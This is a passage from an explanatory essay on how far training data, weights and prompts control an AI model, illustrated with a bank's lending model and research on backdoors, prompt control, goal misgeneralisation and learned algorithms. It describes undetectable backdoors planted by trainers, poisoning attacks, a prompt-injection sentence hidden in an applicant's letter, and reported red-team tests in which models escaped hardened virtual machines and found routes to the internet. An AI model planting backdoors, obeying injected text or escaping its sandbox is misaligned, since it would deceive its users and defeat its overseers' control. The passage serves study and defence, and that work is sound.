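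In the second, the bank gets everything, including the weights, the training data and the random numbers. The trainer has followed the agreed learning method on the agreed data and tampered only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient test can tell this model from an honestly trained one. The proof covers two learning methods, both of which build simple models on random features of the input. It assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. Some of these problems concern grids of points in many dimensions, and cryptographers also rely on their difficulty.

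This is the clearest counterexample to the idea that controlling the training data means controlling the model. The bank chose all the data and the method, but someone else controls the decisions. Retraining would not expose the fraud. The bank would reproduce the backdoor if it reused the company's random numbers, and if it used its own, it would get a somewhat different model whether or not the company was honest. The bank could supply the random numbers itself, but this would help only if it could verify that the company used them. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the known ways of proving this take far more computation than the training, and that they do not help a client who also relies on the company's expertise.

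Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, note that the second result covers only networks with one hidden layer. They also note that, for one of its two methods, an outsider can efficiently find manipulated inputs at least as good as the key holder's, so the key gives no special power. They prove a stronger theorem for deep networks, again with the training data unchanged. Even a tester with unlimited computing power has almost no advantage in telling the altered model from an honest one. Unlike the earlier backdoor, this one lets the key holder make large changes to an input that barely affect the model's output, which no efficient outsider can do under standard cryptographic assumptions. The theorem requires a network whose first layer is a fixed random compression of the input and whose later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences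 too much. Large language models are not built this way. Bogdanov and colleagues mention earlier work that does extend to language models, but it needs heavier cryptography and is far from practical.

A person who can only add training examples is less able to hide a backdoor. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives a proof for attackers whose secret rule reaches the model only through the labels on poisoned examples. If 1,000 labelled examples are enough to teach a model the rule, a defender who obtains 1,000 examples of the same kind can run the same training and get a working copy of the rule. If the rule were too hard for the defender to learn this way, the model could not have learned it either. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, no backdoor was both effective for the attacker and impossible for the defender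 to reconstruct, which agrees with the proof.

The defender still has to obtain those examples with correct labels, and a rare trigger may never turn up. Kaneko's proof also doesn't cover attackers who control the random numbers or the weights. The trainer can therefore hide a rule from the people who chose the data more securely than those people could use the data to hide one from the trainer.

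### Editing the weights

The trainer, or anyone else who can change the finished file, can also skip training and alter the weights directly. The formula then becomes:

weights = A(D, c, s) + edit

The training data D do not limit the last term, the trainer's other choices. Bogdanov and colleagues describe earlier work that made a trained face-recognition network fail on one selected person by changing only its final layer. In Goldwasser and colleagues' first result, the trainer can likewise add a backdoor to any finished classifier without access to its training data. They show that such a backdoor can be made to survive further training, so a bank that fine-tunes the model on its own records may not remove it.

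Direct modification is a means of control for a developer who knows what to change, as Pope said. It gives the same power to a contractor, an employee or an intruder who can write to the file, so a bank that has chosen every training record would still need to control write access.

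## Controlling a model through the data it receives when it decides

The bank can steer an untampered model through the decision data x even after the model's weights are fixed. Rewriting a prompt takes seconds and requires no training run, and a prompt can even supply knowledge that a developer filtered out of the training data. But the bank controls the model this way only if it can find an x that produces the output it wants and nobody else writes any part of x.

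### What a short prompt can reach

Control theory, the mathematics behind autopilots and cruise control, studies how far an operator can steer a system from its current state. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, applied it to language models. The state is the text so far, which grows one token at a time as either the controller or the model adds to it. Some of the text is fixed, such as a customer's message, but the controller can put a prompt in front of it. The reachable set contains every output that at least one such prompt would produce.

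A model is controllable in the full sense if every possible output is reachable from every possible fixed text. Nobody could test that, so Bhargava and colleagues defined a version for prompts of limited length. It starts from a sample of fixed texts, each paired with a target output:

share of targets that no prompt of k tokens or fewer can produce ≤ ε

A model is k-ε controllable on the sample if prompts of at most k tokens can produce at least a fraction 1 − ε of the targets. If k is 10 and ε is 0.03, prompts of at most ten tokens can produce at least 97% of the targets.

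The researchers tested three openly available models, the largest with 40 billion weights. The fixed texts were Wikipedia snippets of 8 to 32 tokens. For each snippet, a computer search looked for a prompt that would make a single target token the model's most likely next token. The prompt did not have to make sense. When the target was the token that came next in the original article, the search succeeded for more than 97% of 5,000 snippets with prompts of ten tokens or fewer. When the target was among the 75 tokens already ranked most likely by a model, it succeeded at least 85% of the time. With targets from anywhere in the ranking, it succeeded 46% of the time in Falcon-7b. Some tokens that had been among the least likely became the most likely after a prompt of four tokens or fewer. The true figures may be higher, because the search can miss a prompt that works.

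Ten tokens can influence a model's output a lot, but this is an unusual kind of control because the definition allows a different prompt for every snippet and the search is given the target in advance. A bank writes one standing instruction for all its applicants. If it knew the right answer for each application, it would not need the model. For prompts of four tokens or more, the search also used the model's gradients, which a customer who rents a commercial model cannot calculate.

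Bhargava and colleagues also proved a limit. It concerns self-attention, the step in which a language model combines information from different tokens. The result is a list of numbers for each token, which one can picture as an arrow. The fixed text pulls the arrow one way and the prompt pulls it another. If part of the fixed text's pull is at right angles to the desired arrow, the prompt has to cancel that part, and each prompt token can contribute only so much. The desired result is therefore out of reach if:

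off-target pull of the fixed text > k × γ

Here γ is an upper bound on how much one prompt token can contribute, and it depends on the weights, the fixed text and the largest size a token's numbers can have. If the off-target pull is 6 and γ is 0.5, no prompt of 11 tokens or fewer can work. A prompt of 12 might work, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. *When control meets large language models* (2026) also concludes that longer prompts extend what a controller can reach. The theorem covers only a single self-attention layer, whereas a language model stacks many of these with other calculations in between.

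### Correcting a model as it goes

A prompt fixed in advance is open-loop control, like a heater set to run for an hour. A thermostat uses feedback, measuring the temperature and correcting it. Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, think feedback could let people govern AI systems without fully understanding them. They point out that aerospace engineers could not fully work out a jet engine on paper, but could measure a few important quantities while it ran and correct those. They also argue that retraining alone can't guarantee behaviour that depends on circumstances nobody listed in advance.

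This is close to the claim about data, and it comes from a field with a good record. But it requires more of the controller, who has to keep measuring and correcting for as long as the model runs. Amo Alonso and Pavone also have in mind corrections to a model's internal activity, which do not go through data.

In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) tested feedback that reaches a model as data, through ordinary conversation. They asked three models with 3 to 4 billion weights for a story with a given level of formality, on a scale from 0 to 1. A classifier scored the story, and the model then received an automatic reply with the requested score, the actual score, and whether the story was too formal or too informal. Cheng and colleagues counted a level as controllable if at least 90% of conversation openings could lead to a story scoring within 0.1 of it.

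After five rounds, none of the three models was controllable across the whole range, though two were when the first request included five examples. The models often overshot the target instead of settling on it, even though the feedback was about as helpful as feedback can be.

A model that can reach every level of formality may still miss when asked for a specific one, such as 0.3. The best of the three models, given examples, typically missed by 0.09. In a separate test without examples, larger models did better, but one with 14 billion weights still missed by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for stories of random formality. Other requests were much easier. One of the small models was almost perfect at producing an odd or even number, or a string of a given length. Cheng and colleagues call controllability "fragile" because it depends so much on the model, the task and the way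 the request is made. These are small models, and current commercial ones would probably do better, but a developer would have to measure that for each task.

### When the prompt contradicts the training data

Control through x can also conflict with control through the training data D. For example, a bank might describe its new lending policy in the prompt while the weights still reflect the old one. Researchers have disagreed about which usually determines the output. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) cites studies in which models often ignored a text that conflicted with what they had learned, but other studies found the opposite.

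In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) attributes much of the disagreement to how researchers set up the conflict between a passage and what the model learned in training. When Shayne Longpre and colleagues swapped the names in existing passages, models ignored the passage about 47% of the time. When Jian Xie and colleagues used fluently written false passages, models followed them about 96% of the time. After a name is swapped, the other details in the passage still fit the original person, which may reveal the swap.

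Jeripity Venkata then ran his own experiment on five models with 450 factual questions, mostly about films, books and similar works. He paired each question with one false sentence, such as one misnaming a film's director. In one version he showed the model the sentence before it answered, and in another, after. In a third, which used 100 of the questions, he instructed the model to rely on its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

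| Model | Sentence shown first | Model answered first | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 71% |

When told to answer only from the document, all five models did so essentially every time. A single sentence of instruction could therefore change the result by around 90 percentage points in the three commercial models at the top of the table, but by much less in the two open models. The training data had a smaller effect, which appeared as a difference between obscure and famous facts. After first giving its own answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandoned that answer on 95% of the obscure facts and 72% of the famous ones.

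These results are encouraging for someone who writes the whole prompt, but the questions were simple, and models don't always benefit from deferring to the prompt. *Task Matters* (2025), by Kaiser Sun, Fan Bai and Mark Dredze, finds that pushing a model to rely on supplied text can do harm when what it learned in training is more reliable.

The prompt may also contradict itself. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, gave seven models prompts that contained conflicting evidence, and found a consistent bias towards the evidence that came earlier. If the bank pastes its new policy below the old one, the model could apply the old one, even though the bank wrote the whole prompt.

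### Text that other people write

In practice, the bank writes only part of the model's input. A language model receives the bank's instructions, the applicant's letter and any retrieved documents as one sequence of tokens. Developers can mark where each part begins and train the model to follow instructions only from some parts, but this behavior is learned and can fail.

Prompt injection exploits a model's tendency to follow what it reads. Someone places text addressed to the model in material it will read. An applicant might attach a letter from an employer containing a sentence that tells the model to treat the stated income as verified. If the model complies, the applicant has made part of the decision. The same tendency is useful in honest cases, because it lets a model prefer a current document to outdated information from its training. According to *DenialRAG* (2026), models often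 follow a retrieved text over what they learned if the text is coherent and sounds authoritative, although stronger or more recent models may resist more. Jeripity Venkata suggests that developers instruct models to check claims from unverified sources against what the models already know, but he did not test this against attackers.

Bhargava and colleagues' framework describes the bank's position quite well. The applicant's letter is part of the fixed text, and the bank can counteract it only with its own prompt. Under their theorem, the more strongly the fixed text steers the model away from the desired result, the more prompt tokens the bank needs.

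Pope held that a jailbroken model follows whoever applied a control technique last, and compared the contest between developers and users to a game of ping-pong, in which nobody would blame the ball for changing direction. The comparison also fits prompt injection. When the hidden sentence works, the applicant controls the model, so control through x depends on who can write in it.

### Inputs that an agent finds for itself

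The comparison fits less well when the model gathers its own inputs. Amo Alonso and Pavone describe a working agent as a loop, which in words looks like this:

next input = current input + the model's action + the world's response

Suppose the bank's agent has to confirm that an applicant's employer exists, so it runs a search and reads one of the results. The bank chose neither the search terms nor the page. The page's author may have written it years ago, without thinking of loan applications or language models. If an outdated address on the page leads the agent to reject the applicant, the agent's own earlier output selected the text that changed its decision, so the last influence on that decision was not a control technique that anyone applied.

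The bank can limit the agent to a list of approved sites, which makes it safer but less useful. The problem also affects the training data in reinforcement learning, because what an agent reads while attempting a task can influence the attempts it learns from.

In October 2026 OpenAI took the most drastic option for its own research and stopped giving frontier models live internet access during training. Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026) reported that the decision followed a series of incidents. According to IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026), OpenAI's reasons were the current limits of alignment research, monitoring and internet infrastructure security. In November the company included the policy in a broader statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*. The Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026) reported from the statement that the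 system automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

This policy is an attempt to regain control of inputs by deciding in advance everything a model can read. It works only as long as the barrier holds. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company had its strongest models attack the barrier. The results included escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between supposedly isolated tasks. The policy also covers research settings but not the products customers use, which are often meant to look things up.

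### Text that the model writes for itself

A language model cut off from the outside world can still add to its own input. If it reasons before it answers, it appends each token it generates to x, and every later token depends on what is already in x. If the bank's instructions and the application take up 1,000 tokens and the model reasons for 20,000, it will have written about 95% of x by the time it finishes reasoning.

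Small chances of a step the bank would not want can then add up. If the model has a 1% chance of taking such a step at each of 100 points in its reasoning, and these chances are independent, the probability that it takes at least one is 63%. Bhargava and colleagues define control so that the controller can intervene at any moment and write the next token. They note that people who build such a system can generally do this, but people who use an existing one may not be able to. They tested only single-token outputs and left the control of long reasoning as an open problem.

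Byrnes made a more general version of this point when he objected to Pope and Belrose that controlling an AI's sensory environment may not give much control over the AI. He gave the example that he can sit in bed, staring into space, and work out something important about string theory. He then has a new belief, and may act on it, without any new information having reached his senses. He expected future AI to be able to do the same.

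Byrnes had in mind AI that works more like a brain, which he distinguished from the language models of the time. When a person thinks about a hard problem for ten minutes, the brain physically changes, and what it learns in the first five minutes is essential to the next five. A language model's weights do not change when it reasons, so a developer can delete the reasoning and start again from the same point, an advantage that Pope had stressed. Byrnes also granted that many of the optimistic arguments looked plausible for AI trained like the language models of 2023, although he found pessimistic ones plausible too.

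His objection still applies in part to models that reason at length, because the text they generate serves some of the functions that changes in the brain serve in a person. A model can combine two facts from its prompt with a third from its training and reach a conclusion that nobody supplied. In principle the weights, the prompt and the random draws determine that conclusion, but a bank that fixes all three may still be unable to foresee it.

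Pope's argument about jailbreaks, which he wrote to meet a different objection, does not answer Byrnes's example. The argument works by finding another person who is in control, and the example has no such person. Pope's best reply is probably that, in practice, a developer can run the same prompt thousands of times, see which conclusions come up, and change the prompt if some of them are bad. This is real power over a language model, and nobody has it over a human thinker, but it depends on the test cases resembling the ones that matter.

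### What a record of inputs and outputs reveals

A developer or regulator who keeps such tests on file has a record of what went in and what came out. For a very simple model, a tiny record is enough to recover the whole rule. Suppose a regulator knows that the bank scores applicants like this, with income and debts in tens of thousands, but does not know the two weights or the constant:

score = income weight × income + debt weight × debts + constant

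The regulator submits three invented applications. One with no income and no debts scores 50, so the constant is 50. One with an income of 1 and no debts scores 54, so the income weight is 4. One with no income and debts of 1 scores 47, so the debt weight is −3. The regulator can now calculate any applicant's score.

The queries have to distinguish between possible rules. If every test applicant's debts are half their income, the rule gives 55 for an income of 2, 60 for an income of 4 and 65 for an income of 6. A rule that ignores debts and adds 2.5 points per unit of income to a base of 50 gives the same three scores. More queries with the same ratio of debts to income would not show which rule the model uses.

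A single real applicant reveals far less. Someone with an income of 3 and debts of 2 scores 56, but they would get the same score under a rule with weights of 2 and 0, which ignores debts, or one with weights of 0 and 3, which ignores income and gives higher scores to people with more debt. Countless other rules also fit. Working out the weights is even harder if the bank returns only approvals and rejections. Doubling both weights, the constant and the pass mark leaves every decision unchanged, so no number of yes-or-no answers can reveal the weights.

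All of this assumes that the regulator knows the form of the rule. Nobody can write down a comparably simple form for a language model, so a record of its behaviour mostly supports statistical statements. Cheng and colleagues give a formula for one kind. If a model's outputs fall into N categories, and a tester wants to have seen every category that occurs with probability p or more, the number of random trials needed is at least N and at least:

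log(δ / N) ÷ log(1 − p)

Here δ is the accepted chance of missing one. With ten categories, and 5% for both p and δ, the tester needs 104 trials. This works for any model, without looking inside it. But the guarantee holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. It doesn't cover a letter that an applicant has worded to trip up the model, and a dishonest trainer's secret trigger may never appear in as many trials as a tester could run.

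### Counterfactual explanations

A rejected applicant usually cares less about the whole rule than about one decision. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output, and usually the smallest one:

choose the new input to minimise: distance from the actual input, provided that the output changes

Suppose the pass mark is 60, and the applicant with an income of 30,000 and debts of 20,000 scored 56. The applicant would have passed with an income of 40,000 or with debts about 13,300 lower. Both explanations are true. Which one describes the smaller change depends on how the bank chooses to compare income with debts, and that choice has nothing to do with how the model works.

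Counterfactuals are useful because anyone who can query the model can find them, and because they tell people something they may be able to act on. They can also expose a problem, such as a model that turns a rejection into an approval when only the postcode changes. But they describe only the model. In reality, a higher income might come with a new job, which would reset the number of years in the current job and could lower the score again.

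Counterfactual explanations also reveal little about how the model reached its decision. A second bank might ignore scores and approve anyone whose income is at least twice their debts. It would reject the same applicant and could truthfully give the same explanation, that an income of 40,000 would have been enough. But the first bank would approve someone with an income of 60,000 and debts of 40,000, who scores 62, while the second would reject them. Even counterfactuals for every possible applicant would not show how a model computes its decisions, because a program that multiplies and adds could make all the same decisions as one that looks up each decision in a table.

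As in a counterfactual test, Jeripity Venkata's experiment on conflicting instructions changed the instruction while keeping the question and the false sentence the same. The answer changed, which shows that the instruction matters but not how a model weighs a document against what it has learned. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) investigated that in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* by examining the internal activity of models from four families. They found that the choice between the two sources lies along a single direction in that activity. Pushing the activity one way along this direction made the models rely more on the prompt, and pushing it the other way made them rely more on their training. Pushing along a direction found using simple factual conflicts also helped models use retrieved documents and follow rules, with no change to the weights or the prompt.

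## Why the same data can produce different decision procedures

Two networks can learn from the same examples, get every one right and still compute their answers differently, just as a formula and a lookup table can make identical loan decisions. Nobody could then work out either network's decision procedure from the training data alone, because both procedures fit the data. The clearest cases come from tasks small enough for researchers to trace most of the computation.

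### Two ways to add on a clock face

One such task is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. A meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours ends at 1, so 10 + 3 = 1 if the numbers wrap at 12. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add numbers that wrap at 59, then worked out how some of the networks did it.

The two networks that Zhong and colleagues examined most closely both arrange the numbers around circles, like hours on a clock face. By their account, one network then adds the angles, a method called the clock algorithm. On a 12-hour face, each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. The sum is 390 degrees, a full turn plus 30, which is the position of 1.

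The other network uses the pizza algorithm, which finds the point halfway between the two numbers. For 10 and 3, this point is about a quarter of the way from the centre to the rim, in the direction midway between 12 and 1. The halfway points for 11 and 2 and for 12 and 1 lie in the same direction but further out, and the one for 5 and 8 lies on the opposite side of the centre. These pairs all add up to 1, and their halfway points fall on one line through the centre. Every other sum has its own line, so the network can find the answer from the line nearest to the point. The area around each line looks like two opposite slices of pizza.

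The pizza algorithm fails for numbers directly opposite each other. For example, 1 and 7 add up to 8, and 2 and 8 add up to 10, but the halfway point of both pairs is the centre of the circle. When the numbers wrap at 59, no two are exactly opposite, but the network easily gets nearly opposite pairs wrong. It therefore uses several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair nearly opposite on one circle is closer together on another. When the researchers left the pizza network with one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles it scored 91.4%, while the clock network scored 100%.

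Each network gives every possible answer c a score and picks the highest. For a single 12-hour circle, the scores for a + b are:

clock score = cos(30° × (a + b − c))

pizza score = |cos(15° × (a − b))| × cos(30° × (a + b − c))

The clock algorithm gives the right answer a score of 1 for every sum. The pizza algorithm gives it 0.97 for 12 + 1, 0.26 for 10 + 3 and 0 for 1 + 7, because its score also depends on how far apart the two numbers are.

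Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the networks apart. They measured how much the right answer's score varied among pairs of numbers the same distance apart, relative to its variation across all pairs. The result is 0 if distance explains all the variation and 1 if it explains none. It was 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network. In a second test, they compared how the scores responded to a small change in each number's position. The similarity was 99% for the pizza network, which averages the two numbers and so treats them alike, and 33% for the clock network. Neither test works on the final answers alone, since both networks get the sums right.

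The training data did not determine which algorithm a network learned. The clock algorithm has to multiply values from the two inputs, which a network can do through self-attention. The pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which simpler parts of the network can compute. Networks tended to learn the clock with ordinary attention and the pizza with fixed attention. Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention between these extremes and found a sharp transition between the two algorithms. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the clock. Some networks appeared to combine the two algorithms. About two thirds of the single-layer networks that learned the task did not use circles, and the researchers left most of those methods for later study.

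### What counts as the same procedure

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one general method, not different algorithms. The method resembles a theorem about remainders. If a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Similarly, each group of neurons narrows down the possible answers, and the groups together single out one.

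In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) trained 703 networks of each of four designs. They found that the networks with ordinary attention, which were supposed to be the clocks, also start by computing something very close to halfway points. They also downloaded one of Zhong and colleagues' own clock networks and found that it does the same. They conclude that the pure clock algorithm does not arise in practice, and that the two earlier tests do not always separate the designs.

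If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, the best-known example of two algorithms from one dataset is weaker than it seemed. But one of their four designs, which receives the two numbers side by side, did form something different. Its first layer arranges the pairs on the surface of a doughnut, where no pairs collapse onto a common centre. They count this as the same family of solutions because flattening the doughnut in the right way gives the pizza's disc. That is reasonable for a mathematician looking for a common principle, but predicting which sums a network is most likely to get wrong still requires knowing which shape it uses, because pairs collapse onto a common centre only in the disc.

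In modular addition, the difference between procedures can hardly affect behaviour. When numbers wrap around at 59, there are only 3,481 possible pairs of numbers to add, and a well-trained network gets all of them right.

### Procedures that part ways outside training

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes a task in which two rules fit the training data but disagree on other inputs. A network has to judge whether a string of brackets is properly formed, as "(())" is. It could check that the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal, or that every closing bracket matches an earlier opening one. Only the first rule accepts "))((", which has equal numbers in the wrong order. The million training examples exclude all strings on which the rules disagree, so either rule gets a perfect score in training. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) reports that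 networks trained on this dataset fall into two groups, one for each rule. The size of each group depends on the architecture, the training settings and the random starting weights.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) describe a similar case from reinforcement learning in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which the player starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles. The agent was rewarded only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and went to the end of the level, still dodging enemies competently. They call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent's skills carried over to the new levels but the intended goal did not.

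Counting coins would not necessarily expose the problem, because the agent might look partly successful. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the moved coin in 59% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck. Langosco and colleagues had to look at where the agent went, and ran further tests to check that it was heading right and not towards the wall beside the coin.

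The agent behaved the same way with several random seeds, so the result was not due to chance. Running right was probably easier to learn. In another of their experiments, the goal in training was a yellow line in a maze. When the agent then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. The reward in training was correct, but it didn't specify whether the goal was yellow things or lines. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity and shows formally that training in an ambiguous environment may produce an agent with the wrong goal.

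A small change to the data fixes the coin problem. Placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of each level could find them anywhere. So a developer who notices the ambiguity has a good deal of control. It is harder to notice it, or to predict which goal an agent will adopt if nobody does. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies such predictions with maze agents that learn to seek one object, or first one and then another.

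### Why training may settle on the simpler procedure

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues regard this kind of ambiguity as a central problem for steering AI through data. In *You Are What You Eat*, they describe how data shapes a model's internal structure, which in turn shapes its behaviour. Developers act directly only on the data. If they move some coins, they have to hope that the model forms a structure for finding coins. A perfect score on the original levels would not show whether it had, because a structure for running right would earn the same score.

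The natural reply is to collect enough data to rule out every wrong procedure. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that even this might not be enough. Training could still settle on a simpler procedure that fits slightly worse, as with the bank's letters with hidden fees. In its usual symbols, the formula from singular learning theory is:

cost ≈ n × L + λ × log n

Here n is the number of examples, L is the average error (the loss), λ is the complexity, and log is the natural logarithm. To find λ, we start with all the weight settings near a solution that have an error within some small margin of the solution's own, and then halve the margin. If half of that region remains, λ is 1, and if a quarter remains, λ is 2.

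In the earlier loan model, the weights on years in the job and years at the address only had to add up to 1. The best settings therefore form a line, and the region around it narrows in only one direction as the margin shrinks. Halving the margin leaves about 71% of the region, so λ is ½. If the records had determined both weights, the region would shrink in two directions, halving the margin would leave half of it, and λ would be 1. A solution whose weights can vary more freely has a lower λ and is simpler in that sense.

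In the letters example, the broad rule of dishonesty had a loss 0.01 higher than the narrow rule and a λ 10 lower. The learner switches from the broad rule to the narrow one at about 9,100 letters, where 0.01 × n and 10 × log n are both about 91. The switch is abrupt because the difference between these two quantities is the logarithm of the odds. The odds are about 19,000 to 1 in favour of the broad rule at 8,000 letters and about 2,700 to 1 against it at 10,000.

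If two procedures fit the data equally well, as in the bracket task, only λ determines which one is preferred. More examples of the same kind then strengthen the preference for the simpler procedure, even if the developer wanted the other one.

The theory is much less precise than these odds suggest. The formula is asymptotic, so it becomes accurate only as n grows very large, and it omits some smaller terms. If those terms differed by 5 between the two procedures, the crossing point would move by about 560 examples.

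The formula also describes an idealised Bayesian learner rather than gradient descent, the step-by-step method developers use. Gradient descent follows a single path and may reach a different solution. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge this, but cite an experiment by Carroll and others in which ordinary training first approached a simple solution and later moved to a more complex one, much as the theory would suggest. The simple solution generalised while the complex one memorised its examples, so a preference for simplicity is not always harmful.

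Bayesian learning also has no counterpart to the learning rule, which developers choose. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) changed the rule while keeping the data and the starting weights the same. They trained networks on addition modulo 31, with 40% of the sums held back for testing. Every network learned its training sums, but networks trained with some learning rules never solved the held-out ones.

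The networks that generalised all used the same circle-based method, but spread it over different numbers of neurons. With standard training, a layer of 256 neurons behaved roughly as if 154 shared the work equally. With a rule that gave each neuron an equally strong learning signal, the figure was 254. Accuracy on the test sums was similar, at 99.8% and 97.6%, but the more concentrated networks later learned subtraction about twice as fast, while the more evenly spread ones coped better when the researchers deleted neurons.

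Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also consider the objection that developers don't need a theory because they have built today's models largely by trial and error. The paper compares this to early steam engines. Tinkering worked until people ran the engines at higher pressures and temperatures, and then accidents made a theory of heat necessary. The comparison doesn't prove that AI will go the same way, but developers using trial and error would find the coin agent's fault only if somebody thought of moving the coin.

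### Whether capable models become alike inside

Differences like these might matter less in larger models. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and others proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models represent things in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable, even if they differ in architecture, training data, or the kind of data they process, such as text or images. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, although researchers disagree on what the models converge to.

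If this extended to decision procedures, a regulator could learn a lot about one model by studying another. But a developer would have less control over those procedures through the choice of training data, because models trained on different data would still develop similar ones.

How similar two models appear depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity. One method compares which items each model represents as close together. If six of a sentence's ten nearest neighbours in one model are also among its ten nearest in another, the overlap is 60%. Other methods compare the whole pattern of distances. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger and colleagues checked how much similarity each method would find by chance. According to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), model size alone can inflate the scores,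 and after a correction for this, most of the convergence disappeared from the whole-pattern measures but not from the nearest-neighbour ones. This means that larger models increasingly place the same items close together, but the distances between items do not become much more alike.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, attribute such disagreements to each measure setting a different standard for "the same". They find that the training procedure and objective determine which of these standards separately trained models reliably meet. Comparing raw weights can make models look more different than they are. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) finds that the features learned in two training runs with different seeds match once a researcher rotates one model's internal coordinates to align with the other's. This held for a toy model and for Pythia-70m, a small language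 model.

Even a perfect match between representations would not guarantee the same decision procedure. Zhong and colleagues' two networks both put the numbers on circles but, on their account, used the circles differently. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights also processed their inputs in similar ways but diverged when they reasoned about them. On a measure where 1 is a perfect match, trained models scored 0.612 and models with random weights scored 0.864. Some of the similarity therefore comes from shared architecture, and training made the models less alike. These figures deserve some caution because they come from one of the whole-pattern measures that Gröger and colleagues found to need correcting.

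### Choosing data to produce a procedure

Wang and Murfet, who also worked on *You Are What You Eat*, have since tried to give developers a way to use the link between data and structure. Their method, patterning, is a form of machine teaching that starts with the internal structure someone wants a model to have and calculates which changes to the data would produce it.

They first measure how each structure responds to slightly more of each kind of data. For small changes, this gives a simple equation:

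change in structure = χ × change in data

Here χ is the table of measured responses. Suppose one more unit of data A raises some measure of a structure by 2, and one more unit of data B raises it by 1. To raise the measure by 5 with the smallest change to the data, as measured by the sum of squared changes, the developer adds two units of A and one of B. If no kind of data affects the structure, the method cannot produce it.

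Wang and Murfet first worked with language models of 3 million weights. They targeted the induction circuit, which lets a model continue a phrase that appeared earlier in the same text. They found the tokens most closely connected with this circuit and changed how much those tokens counted in training. The circuit hardly formed when the tokens did not count at all, and it formed earlier than usual when they counted two or four times as much.

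The second test used the bracket task. Wang and Murfet looked for training examples that would make one of the two rules more complex for a network, which should push training towards the other rule. They created more examples of each useful type and trained 100 networks on each new dataset. The table gives the networks' average accuracy on strings such as "))((", where matching brackets gives the right answer but counting them does not.

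| Training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 31% |
| Changed to favour counting | 0.4% |
| Changed to favour matching | 49.7% |

All 100 networks trained on the second dataset learned to count. This is strong evidence that data can determine which decision procedure a network learns, especially because every added example fits both rules and so does not directly favor either. The result also gives some support to the idea that a theory of Bayesian learning can guide ordinary training.

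The third dataset worked less well. The researchers meant it to make counting more complex, but the new examples made both rules simpler, matching more than counting. They suspect the changes were too large for an equation that holds only for small ones. Many of the networks still learned to count, so a developer who wanted the matching rule could not have relied on a single training run to produce it.

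Wang and Murfet note that the measurements require a lot of computation, that they tested only small models, and that the link between these structures and safety needs more study. Their method is also little evidence that a developer can control a model without understanding it, because they chose the new examples by taking measurements inside networks that had already learned each rule. A developer who knows both rules could more easily add "))((" to the training data with the right label, much as Langosco and colleagues moved some of the coins. Patterning would be most useful when nobody knows which procedures the model might learn, and so nobody can write an example that distinguishes them, but Wang and Murfet knew both rules in the bracket task from the start.

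## What reading the training data reveals

Someone who reads a model's training data may not be able to tell which decision procedure the model will learn, but may still find faults likely to affect the model. Pope thought that training data is easier to inspect than weights, and he is right about many common faults.

### Faults that inspection finds

A simple table of occupations can show the bank in seconds that, say, only 600 of its 200,000 past borrowers were self-employed, which would leave the model with little evidence about that group. Comparing each recorded outcome with the borrower's payment history reveals wrong labels, such as a repaid loan marked as a default. A search for 16-digit numbers finds card details pasted into the notes.

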